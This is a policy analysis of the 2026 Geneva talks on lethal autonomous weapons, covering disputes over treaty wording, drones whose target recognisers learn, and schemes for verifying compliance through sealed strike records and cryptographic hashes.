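"Human intervention" is also a loose term. An operator who taps "accept" on the drone's proposed update has intervened, even if they know nothing about how the new version behaves.

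The word "significantly" was later dropped. By the final session, delegations were arguing about "substantial", which appeared in a related provision on reviewing modified weapons. Britain proposed "material" there because lawyers who review weapons know that standard better, and Mozambique also thought it clearer. In den Bosch then used "material" throughout the text, saying that terms like "substantially" carried "a certain level of unhelpful ambiguity".

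Lawyers generally call a change material if it could affect a decision, even if the change is small, whereas people can argue that a small change is not "significant". Suppose learning raises the share of civilian lorries that a drone mistakes for tanks from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. In a test on 1,000 lorries, testers would expect three mistakes instead of one, a difference that could easily be luck, and an official might call it insignificant. A commander whose drones will encounter 10,000 lorries should expect 30 wrongful strikes instead of 10, which could well affect the decision to use them. Replacing "significant" with "material" is therefore an improvement, but it doesn't make small changes any easier to detect, and somebody still has to judge which changes would affect the commander's decision.

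Türkiye gave its own interpretation a few hours before the group adopted the report. In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that the clause still let a weapon act on its own, for instance to navigate or protect itself, within limits that a person had approved beforehand. This is sensible for navigation, which does not change what a drone attacks, but more troubling for self-protection if that includes firing at whatever the weapon identifies as a threat. Türkiye's wording also fits the narrow reading, because a commander who authorised attacks on "armoured vehicles" would arguably have authorised attacks on anything the recogniser later labels as one.

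The statement does not bind other states, but nobody spoke when the chair invited further comments, so Türkiye can cite the lack of a reply if the clause comes up again.

### The dispute over explainability

Under the December draft, states were to use testing, guidance and training to make sure that commanders and operators understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations. The draft did not require anyone to be able to explain what a weapon did. The July 2026 draft went considerably further. As the ICRC described it, paragraph 39(c) required the weapon's functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

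Traceability was the least familiar of these terms. According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, Britain's delegate explained that it means being able to reconstruct a system's history, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs, and that it generally has nothing to do with tracing a weapon back to the person responsible. If a drone hit a bus, investigators would want to know which version of the recogniser was running, what images it was trained on and what the drone's camera recorded. Engineers can keep all of these records for a neural network. The logic behind the network's outputs is harder to reconstruct, because the calculation is available but may not give a reason that a person could follow.

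Some delegations objected that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are not agreed terms in IHL and have no shared interpretation. Britain agreed that none of them has a distinct legal meaning, but suggested dropping only "traceable" and keeping a requirement that a system's behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Mexico and Peru supported explainability and traceability. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of such weapons than almost any other country, defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want them.

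The objection is accurate, but it's a weak reason to leave the words out. The CCW has given technical words a legal meaning before. Its amended protocol on mines requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and a technical annex sets the test, which is a signal equivalent to that of at least 8 grams of iron. Drafters could set a similar test here, for instance by calling a strike explainable if investigators can rerun the decision from stored data and identify the software version that made it. A frozen neural network could meet that modest standard.

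The objectors have a better case without a definition, because one defence ministry might accept a heat map as an explanation while another demands a full account of the network's reasoning, and both could claim to comply.

The argument over vocabulary reflected a disagreement about what the text was for. A government that regards it as a summary of existing law will object to any requirement that existing law lacks. The United States told the group on 3 September that the text should state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not a legal principle. Its delegate called this "a technical exercise" and noted that the countries represented are parties to different treaties. New requirements will be much less of a problem for governments that want new law, because adding them is the reason to write a treaty.

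In his revision of 3 September, In den Bosch sought a compromise by keeping the disputed terms but explaining what they required in this context. Since nobody can guarantee that a person understands something, states would instead have to ensure that it "can be understood". This requirement is more realistic but weaker. Unless the separate provisions on training were enforced, an army could meet it by providing a clear manual, even if its operators never read it.

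### What the parties adopted

The outcome was still open on the morning of 4 September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition might prevent a deal (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus.

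The paragraph numbers changed in almost every draft, which makes clauses hard to trace from one draft to the next. The last column combines the text from the final day with the chair's later summary.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the weapons | I.1 in December 2025; 25 in July 2026 | Paragraph 25, with new wording |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | III.2 in December; 32 in July | Probably kept, since the summary refers to prohibitions |
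| Rule against making or transferring unlawful weapons | III.4 in December; 34 in July | Deleted on 3 September |
| No material change to mission parameters by the system | III.7.C in December; apparently 37(d) on 3 September | Paragraph 36(d) |
| Legal reviews | IV.1 and IV.2 in December | Paragraph 37 |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not listed in December; 39(c) in July | A requirement that use and anticipated effects "can be understood"; the four terms may not have survived |

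The last row is uncertain because the chair didn't mention explainability when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later. In his speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed human judgement and control, accountability, and measures to reduce risk. He said those measures rested on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. If explainability survived, it is probably in a softer form than in July.

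The definition is better documented, because EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it from the adopted report. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by an operator. In den Bosch stated for the record that coverage depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Like the American directive, the definition can exclude a weapon if people have chosen the particular formation it will attack, but not if they have only named a class of targets. It therefore seems not to cover an FPV drone that only keeps flying at the vehicle its pilot selected.

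Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The chair thought the new phrase meant the same thing, but that is doubtful, according to EJIL: Talk!, because in a network the sensor, the software and the weapon may combine differently from one attack to the next. Components that are not weapons might then need a legal review just because they can contribute to an autonomous attack.

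This could matter a lot for retraining. Suppose an army runs one recogniser on a server that sends targets to 200 drones, which attack without further approval. If the server counts as part of each weapon, a single update modifies 200 weapons and may need a review. If it doesn't, the army could change what all 200 drones attack without modifying anything that counts as a weapon under the text. The broader definition is safer on this point, even if nobody intended it.

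### Three drones under the adopted text

The elements are not yet binding. Comparing three drones that search for tanks and differ only in how they learn helps show the elements' likely effect. The comparison assumes that the mission-parameters clause kept its December meaning with "material" in place of "significantly".

The drone with a frozen model raises the fewest problems. Because it can't learn in flight, the mission-parameters clause requires only that no other part of its software loosen the commander's limits, for instance by widening the search area when it finds nothing. Lawyers review the drone before it enters service and again if somebody modifies it. The ban on unforeseeable effects still applies to every attack. A commander who has only summer test results may not be able to anticipate what the drone will strike in snow, and the December draft gives no error rate at which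 launching it becomes unlawful.

Now suppose developers retrain the recogniser every week and install the new version between flights. Because people make the change, the provision on modified weapons applies, not the mission-parameters clause. Under it, states should review changes that materially affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its expected effects. Most retraining could qualify, since it is meant to change what the drone recognises. As with reviews under Article 36, an army would have to test each version to find out, which means a test every week and a legal review after some of them. Ukraine depends on rapid updates but still supported a separate provision on modifications, calling it "an important safeguard against misuse of technologies".

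An army might automate the weekly cycle, so that the drones upload their recordings at night and a server trains a new version and installs it by morning. If no person examines that version before it flies, this differs from self-modification mainly in that the drone is on the ground when its software changes. In that case, the mission-parameters clause should arguably apply after all.

A drone that learns in flight is acceptable if it learns only to steer. If its recogniser learns, the clause covers the drone on the broad reading but may not on the narrow one. If the clause doesn't cover it, the drone would have to be prohibited under the ban on unforeseeable effects. That ban requires the commander to anticipate the effects of every version the drone might become before it lands, which nobody could do if the recogniser's learning were unrestricted.

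A more limited kind of learning might pass. Engineers could freeze the recogniser and let the drone adjust only its confidence threshold, never below the level used in testing. The drone would then attack only objects that the tested version would also have accepted. It would miss more tanks, but it could not learn to attack excavators. A treaty could allow such learning without weakening its ban, and a simple program could enforce the limit.

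The December draft says that states "should" take the measures on mission parameters, but it words the bans as prohibitions. Türkiye's statement lists several paragraphs of the final text that use "must". Paragraph 36, which contains the only clause that names machine learning, is not among them, so that clause is probably still a recommendation.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group asked the CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how to continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. On 23 October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed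 a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, still with the aim of producing a draft protocol.

Support for negotiating had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Under majority voting, those 66 could have opened negotiations on their own. During the conference, the campaign published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Part of the difference may be that some states want a binding instrument but have not accepted this text as its basis.

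In September, Russia had welcomed the report and offered to help agree a new mandate, but said it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, that human control was important, and that each state should choose the form of that control. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Under that position, a state could endorse every element without changing its weapons.

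The United States was less hostile to the text than reports of its opposition suggest. On 3 September the US delegate said the draft seemed to handle the two-tier structure well and to be robust enough to move the conversation forward. His reservations were about how it described the law. Washington has opposed a treaty on the ground that existing law and better national reviews are enough, and his comments are consistent with that position.

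Israel receives less attention in accounts of the talks, but CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names it alongside the United States and Russia as an arms producer whose opposition weakened the result. China's position was more ambiguous. It supported developing rules for emerging technologies within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, which a government could say whether it favoured a treaty or expected others to block one.

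The conference ran into Saturday 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord, meaning to work it out in detail, by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. This goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate to formulate elements, but governments could complete the text and call it a political declaration.

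Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The delay is a particular problem for weapons that learn, because two more years of talks may use up much of the time states have left to ban learning during use before armies rely on it. But the clauses that matter most for learning need better definitions, and the new mandate gives the group time to write them, if its members want to.

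### Whether to leave the CCW

States that want a treaty could pursue one without consensus through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly held informal consultations on the subject in New York in May 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons. A further resolution could open treaty negotiations. Like-minded governments could also hold their own conference, as happened with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

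The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent for taking a blocked text to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The elements of September 2026 would be convenient to transfer in the same way, since every CCW party has already accepted them in some form. Supporters of the elements could also restore what they gave up to get consensus, starting with the rule on making and transferring unlawful weapons.

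The General Assembly would include more countries, because at least 65 UN members are outside the CCW and have no vote in it. The CCW deals with armed conflict, but a separate treaty could also cover police and border forces. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons built to target people may come to be used in law enforcement, where the rules on lethal force are much stricter than in war.

The CCW's recent record strengthens the case for leaving it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, its parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three planned days to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes. They did little beyond administrative business, although 42 countries had just said they were ready to negotiate.

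Those who want to keep the talks in the CCW point out that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all parties to it. Russia has said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Britain argues that the CCW is uniquely suited to the work because it brings together legal, military and technical expertise. That expertise is valuable for clauses on learning. The useful debate over "material" and "traceable", for example, depended on delegates who knew how lawyers review weapons and how engineers record a model's history.

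A treaty without the major military powers would also leave many of the most advanced weapons outside its rules. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the mine ban because they feared the Russian army, which the ban did not restrain. Governments near Russia would probably be even more reluctant to give up autonomous weapons that Russia was using.

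This is a serious objection, but it holds only if the CCW can restrain those powers. So far the CCW has produced a text that Russia interprets as requiring no new restrictions. The realistic choice may be between a stronger treaty without the major powers and a weak declaration with them. A stronger treaty could still have some effect on countries outside it, because its members could refuse to supply components or to host weapons that broke its rules. It could also define "mission parameters" and "explainable", and other armies might borrow those definitions.

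The majority could use the next two years to prepare a General Assembly resolution, and announce now that it will put the resolution to a vote if the CCW has no binding protocol by 2028. Governments that object to particular clauses would then have a reason to negotiate over them in Geneva, because blocking the text there would no longer stop it. Leaving the CCW talks immediately would waste a mandate that the majority has only just obtained, but waiting without a plan would be worse, since a state that doesn't want any treaty loses nothing by talking until 2028.

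## Checking compliance with a rule about software

A treaty from the Geneva talks could forbid weapons to change how they select targets during a mission, but inspecting a drone's hardware would not show whether it complied. The camera, chip and warhead would be the same whether the target-recognition software was fixed or still learning, and a technician can swap one kind of software for the other in minutes. Opponents of a ban conclude that nobody could enforce it, so honest states would give up weapons that learn during missions while their rivals kept them.

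In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), the physicist Jürgen Altmann discusses this objection for autonomous weapons in general. He quotes a US national commission that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", although the commission also wanted research into ways of verifying it. Verification is a real problem, but Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used it as a pretext when they disliked an agreement for other reasons.

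### What an inspector could look for

Older arms control agreements mostly limited things that people could count, such as missiles and tanks. Sauer (2021) argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that this approach fails for autonomy, because almost any weapon could have autonomous functions and nobody can see them from outside. Reading the code would not help much either, because armed forces would consider it far too intrusive and, as Altmann points out, could load a different program as soon as the inspectors left.

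In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggest four ways round the difficulty of checking compliance with rules about software. States could accept intrusive inspections, restrict the physical features of weapons, regulate behaviour that outsiders can observe, or limit access to computing power. Limiting computing power would do little to prevent systems from learning in use, since a small recogniser can adapt on a cheap chip.

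Testing a system's observable behaviour is more promising, and inspectors would not need to see any code. They could show a drone the same 1,000 images before and after a flight. A frozen recogniser should give the same answers both times, apart from tiny rounding differences, but one that has learned may not. However, a dishonest state could write software that detects the test and switches to the approved model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests. The test would also miss any learning that left those 1,000 answers unchanged.

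### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, gave up on proving in advance what a weapon could do. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours a ban, and proposed checking afterwards what a weapon had done. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target, so the evidence they wanted was evidence of a human decision:

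1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A device called a glass box, whose design is open to everyone, stores a short code computed from the record, together with the time of the command.
3. The station sends the code and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired.
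4. An international body collects the codes during regular inspections.
5. If somebody disputes a strike, the state hands over the original record, and the body checks it against the code.

The command must come before the shot. The station's code on the weapon also shows that the two were in contact at the time, which would be hard to explain if the weapon had acted alone. Altmann expects the body to ask for records some months after a strike, when they no longer matter to the fighting.

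The code in the second step is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and the same file always gives the same string. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one starting with 185f8db3. Changing a single pixel in an hour of video would change the string just as much. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the video, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

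Depositing a hash is therefore like leaving a sealed envelope with a notary. The state reveals nothing when it deposits the hash, but it cannot later pass off a different record as the original. This protection can weaken over time. Researchers have found ways to make two different files with the same hash under two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so a treaty would need a procedure for replacing its hash function.

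### What a hash would prove about learning

The scheme needs some changes to test whether a model has learned, because a weapon with a human operator can still have a recogniser that changes. A state could deposit a hash of the model's parameters when its lawyers approve a version. The glass box on the drone would then recompute the hash at launch and just before each strike to check that the parameters had not changed.

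If all three hashes match, the parameters were the same at those three moments. If the hash at launch differs from the approved one, somebody installed another version, perhaps an update that the state had not yet registered. If the hash changes between launch and strike, the parameters changed in flight. Learning is the most likely cause, but a memory fault that altered one digit would also change the hash. The hashes cannot show whether a change was trivial or whether the drone had begun to mistake excavators for tanks.

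A matching hash also doesn't prove that the drone behaved as it did in tests. Some recognisers compare camera images with a library of stored examples, so adding a picture to the library can give the drone a new kind of target without changing any parameters. The hash would have to cover the library, the confidence threshold and anything else that affects the choice of target. Even a frozen, correctly registered model can be bad at telling buses from tanks.

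A more basic weakness is that a drone could store the approved model for the glass box to read but aim with another. To catch this, inspectors could run the images from a disputed strike through the registered model and see whether it picks the same target. If it picked a different one, and rounding couldn't explain the difference, that would be strong evidence of cheating. A match would be weaker evidence of compliance, because two versions of a recogniser agree about most images.

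Learning leaves evidence that a hidden, unused autonomous mode does not, because drones that learn separately end up with different parameters. Inspectors could check for this by reading the hashes of every drone in a unit, which should all match registered versions if the unit has complied. The inspection would need to be unannounced, because an army with an hour's warning could reload all the drones with a registered version.

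### Secrecy and the newer technical proposals

Rerunning a strike requires access to the model, and an enemy who had a copy could try out disguises on it until one worked. The hashes themselves reveal nothing, but each comes with a time stamp, so a thief who stole the whole collection would learn how many strikes an army made and when. A rival's intelligence service would find that useful. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore slightly too optimistic when they write that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish". The body could reduce the damage by collecting the hashes late.

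Computer scientists are developing ways to test a model without seeing it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran. The owner doesn't have to reveal the model, nor the auditor the test. Inspectors could use this method to rerun a model's decision in a disputed strike and see only the result. But both sides have to trust the processor, and the United States and China have little reason to trust chips that the other designed. A state that owns the hardware can also take as long as it likes to try to break into the sealed part.

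Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. The methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and much of the technology does not exist yet. A drone's recognition software needs far fewer chips, so most of these methods do not apply to it. Whistleblowing still does, because the people who write and load the learning software could report it. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations, although this works badly in countries that imprison people for doing so.

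### Forged records and destroyed weapons

A hash proves that a record has not changed since it was deposited, but the record may have been false from the start. A state could feed staged video into the control station and seal that footage. It could also leave the glass box off some drones. To notice strikes missing from its list, the body would have to compare the list with wreckage, satellite pictures and witness accounts, and the fighting destroys much of this evidence. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study methods of cheating.

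Many of the drones at issue blow up with their targets. For these, Altmann proposes that the weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, so that the station can compute both hashes. But jamming often cuts that link, so the scheme would tend to lose the records of the flights on which a drone acts alone. A hash taken on the ground before launch would survive, but it would show only which model the drone took off with.

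Designers could make it physically harder for a drone to learn. They might store the model in memory that the drone cannot rewrite, and have a small separate program reload it every few minutes. Any learning would then last only until the next reload. This would stop an army from breaking the rule by accident, but not one determined to cheat. Inspectors could also examine the memory chip.

Inspectors also need not check everything. Suppose an army makes 10,000 strikes in a year and the body examines 300 records at random. If 100 strikes used a model that had changed in flight, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

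1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the army cheated only 20 times, in one decisive battle, the chance of catching it falls to about 46 per cent. Both figures assume that the cheating is visible in the record, which it would not be if the record were forged. Altmann would allow challenges as well as random checks, so that other states could ask directly about a suspicious battle. In the case of learning, suspicion might arise if one unit's drones began to hit a new kind of vehicle without an update.

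None of this applies to armed groups, which sign no treaties and can build drones from commercial parts and freely available software. A state could also give a learning drone to a friendly militia and deny involvement in what it did. Rules on transfer would help, which is another reason to regret that the Geneva group deleted one. But inspectors have never been able to stop militias from laying mines either, and a rule that binds only states would still cover the forces with the most drones.

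### Agreements with and without inspectors

States have often accepted limits that nobody could check. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers as rules that states regularly respect without any compliance measures. The wider record is less tidy:

| Agreement | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | None of substance | The Soviet Union signed, then ran a huge secret programme |
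| US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Data exchange and on-site inspections | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991; the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of fielding a banned one |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Declarations and an international inspectorate | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None | States have generally complied |
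| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | National reports, procedures for inquiry, monitoring by campaigners | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines; several governments near Russia moved to leave in 2025 |

Inspectors were neither necessary for compliance nor enough to secure it. They did help, because destroying thousands of missiles takes a good deal of confidence that the other side is doing the same. But when a government badly wanted the weapon, checking could at most give others warning.

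The protocol on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for a rule about software, because it also depends on something hard to see, in this case the purpose a laser was designed for. It bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but permits lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even though some of those can also damage eyes. Armies gave up little, since the useful lasers stayed lawful. They did not hold back for lack of technology, as both the United States and China had developed portable laser weapons by the mid-1990s. Soldiers' horror of being blinded probably helped, as did the knowledge that an enemy could do the same to them.

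Scharre and Lamberth find from the history of arms control that states are more willing to limit a weapon if its military value seems low compared with the horror it causes. They also find that agreements are more likely to last if the limit is simple, states can show that they are complying, and only a few countries need to take part.

By these measures a ban on learning in use has mixed prospects. It would probably sacrifice little military advantage, since retraining between flights would stay lawful. But the practice arouses no special revulsion, because being killed by a drone that learned in flight is no worse than being killed by one that didn't. The rule is simple only if the treaty says exactly what must not change. Violations would also be harder to detect than under the laser protocol, because a doctor can recognise a soldier blinded by a laser, but nobody can tell from a burnt-out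 lorry whether the drone's parameters had changed. The laser protocol shows that states can comply with an unverified rule about design, but it would be rash to expect equal compliance with a rule on learning without any checks.

### Would rivals cheat?

Fear of cheating can make an agreement fail even if no state initially intends to cheat. Altmann explains that a state that expects others to secretly keep a banned weapon has a reason to keep some too. How strong that reason is depends on how valuable the weapon is.

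Gubrud and Altmann argue that powerful autonomous weapons would need large test programmes, which are difficult to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they conclude that records, inspections and ordinary intelligence should persuade states that the risk of being caught outweighs benefits that are "uncertain and hypothetical". Their argument is less convincing for weapons that learn during use, because an army can try out much of the learning in a simulator indoors. The army would still need flight trials before trusting the result, but an outside observer would see little difference between these and trials of a drone whose software stays fixed.

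The better reply is that a state would gain little by cheating and would put its own troops at risk from drones they could not predict. Because software is easy to change, honest states that have kept up their research can also respond within weeks if a rival is caught cheating, whereas a country that has scrapped its missiles needs years to replace them. This argument is weakest in a long war with heavy jamming, when drones may go weeks without an update and a losing army will accept almost any risk. No inspection scheme is likely to work in those conditions.

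Sauer accepts most of the difficulties and still wants binding rules. He would oblige states to keep human control over the use of force, rather than define a forbidden class of weapon and count its members. His strategic argument is that forces that react faster than people can think remove the human pause that might stop a crisis from escalating. This danger is greater with weapons that learn, because two such forces would adapt to each other in ways that neither side had tested. His other main argument is that being killed by an algorithm violates human dignity, even if the dead are all soldiers. That argument applies as much to a model that no longer changes as to one that keeps learning.

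Sauer suggests that governments first agree on common language about human control, then compare detailed cases of particular weapons, and finally set standards that vary with the weapon and its surroundings. He hopes public opinion will press them to act, citing surveys by campaigners in which 52 per cent of Americans, 59 per cent of Chinese and 60 per cent of Russians opposed such weapons. Opinion polls probably have little influence on the governments in Beijing and Moscow. In 2021 Sauer thought the Geneva process would probably yield only "soft law", such as a political declaration, and the mandate of November 2026 leaves that outcome open.

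### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The two strongest military powers have preferred pledges. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The pledge is not a treaty and provides for no inspections, but it is credible because neither government seems to want software to launch its missiles. It covers only one decision, which very few people can make, and does not apply to the conventional weapons that are likely to learn.

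The 2026 talks promised more but put less in writing. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wu's Associated Press report, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The statement contained nothing about human control of weapons.

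President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. He described it in three ways that differ in meaning. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

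The first version would rule out every autonomous weapon. The last would allow nearly all of them, because a general who orders an offensive has launched the operation, whatever targets the drones then select. None of the three refers to learning.

China's written account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article presents this as Xi's view rather than a joint agreement, and does not mention weapons. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. More than a week after the meeting, which Euronews covered the same day in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi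 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

An oral pledge with three meanings might be a start, but it is a poor substitute for a treaty because nobody could say what would break it. The incident channel could be useful if a drone attacked an unintended target and the other side had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Altmann also suggests that, before any treaty exists, states could voluntarily deposit sealed records with an intermediary that both sides trust. The United States and China could try this with the hashes of a few frozen models, without showing each other any code.
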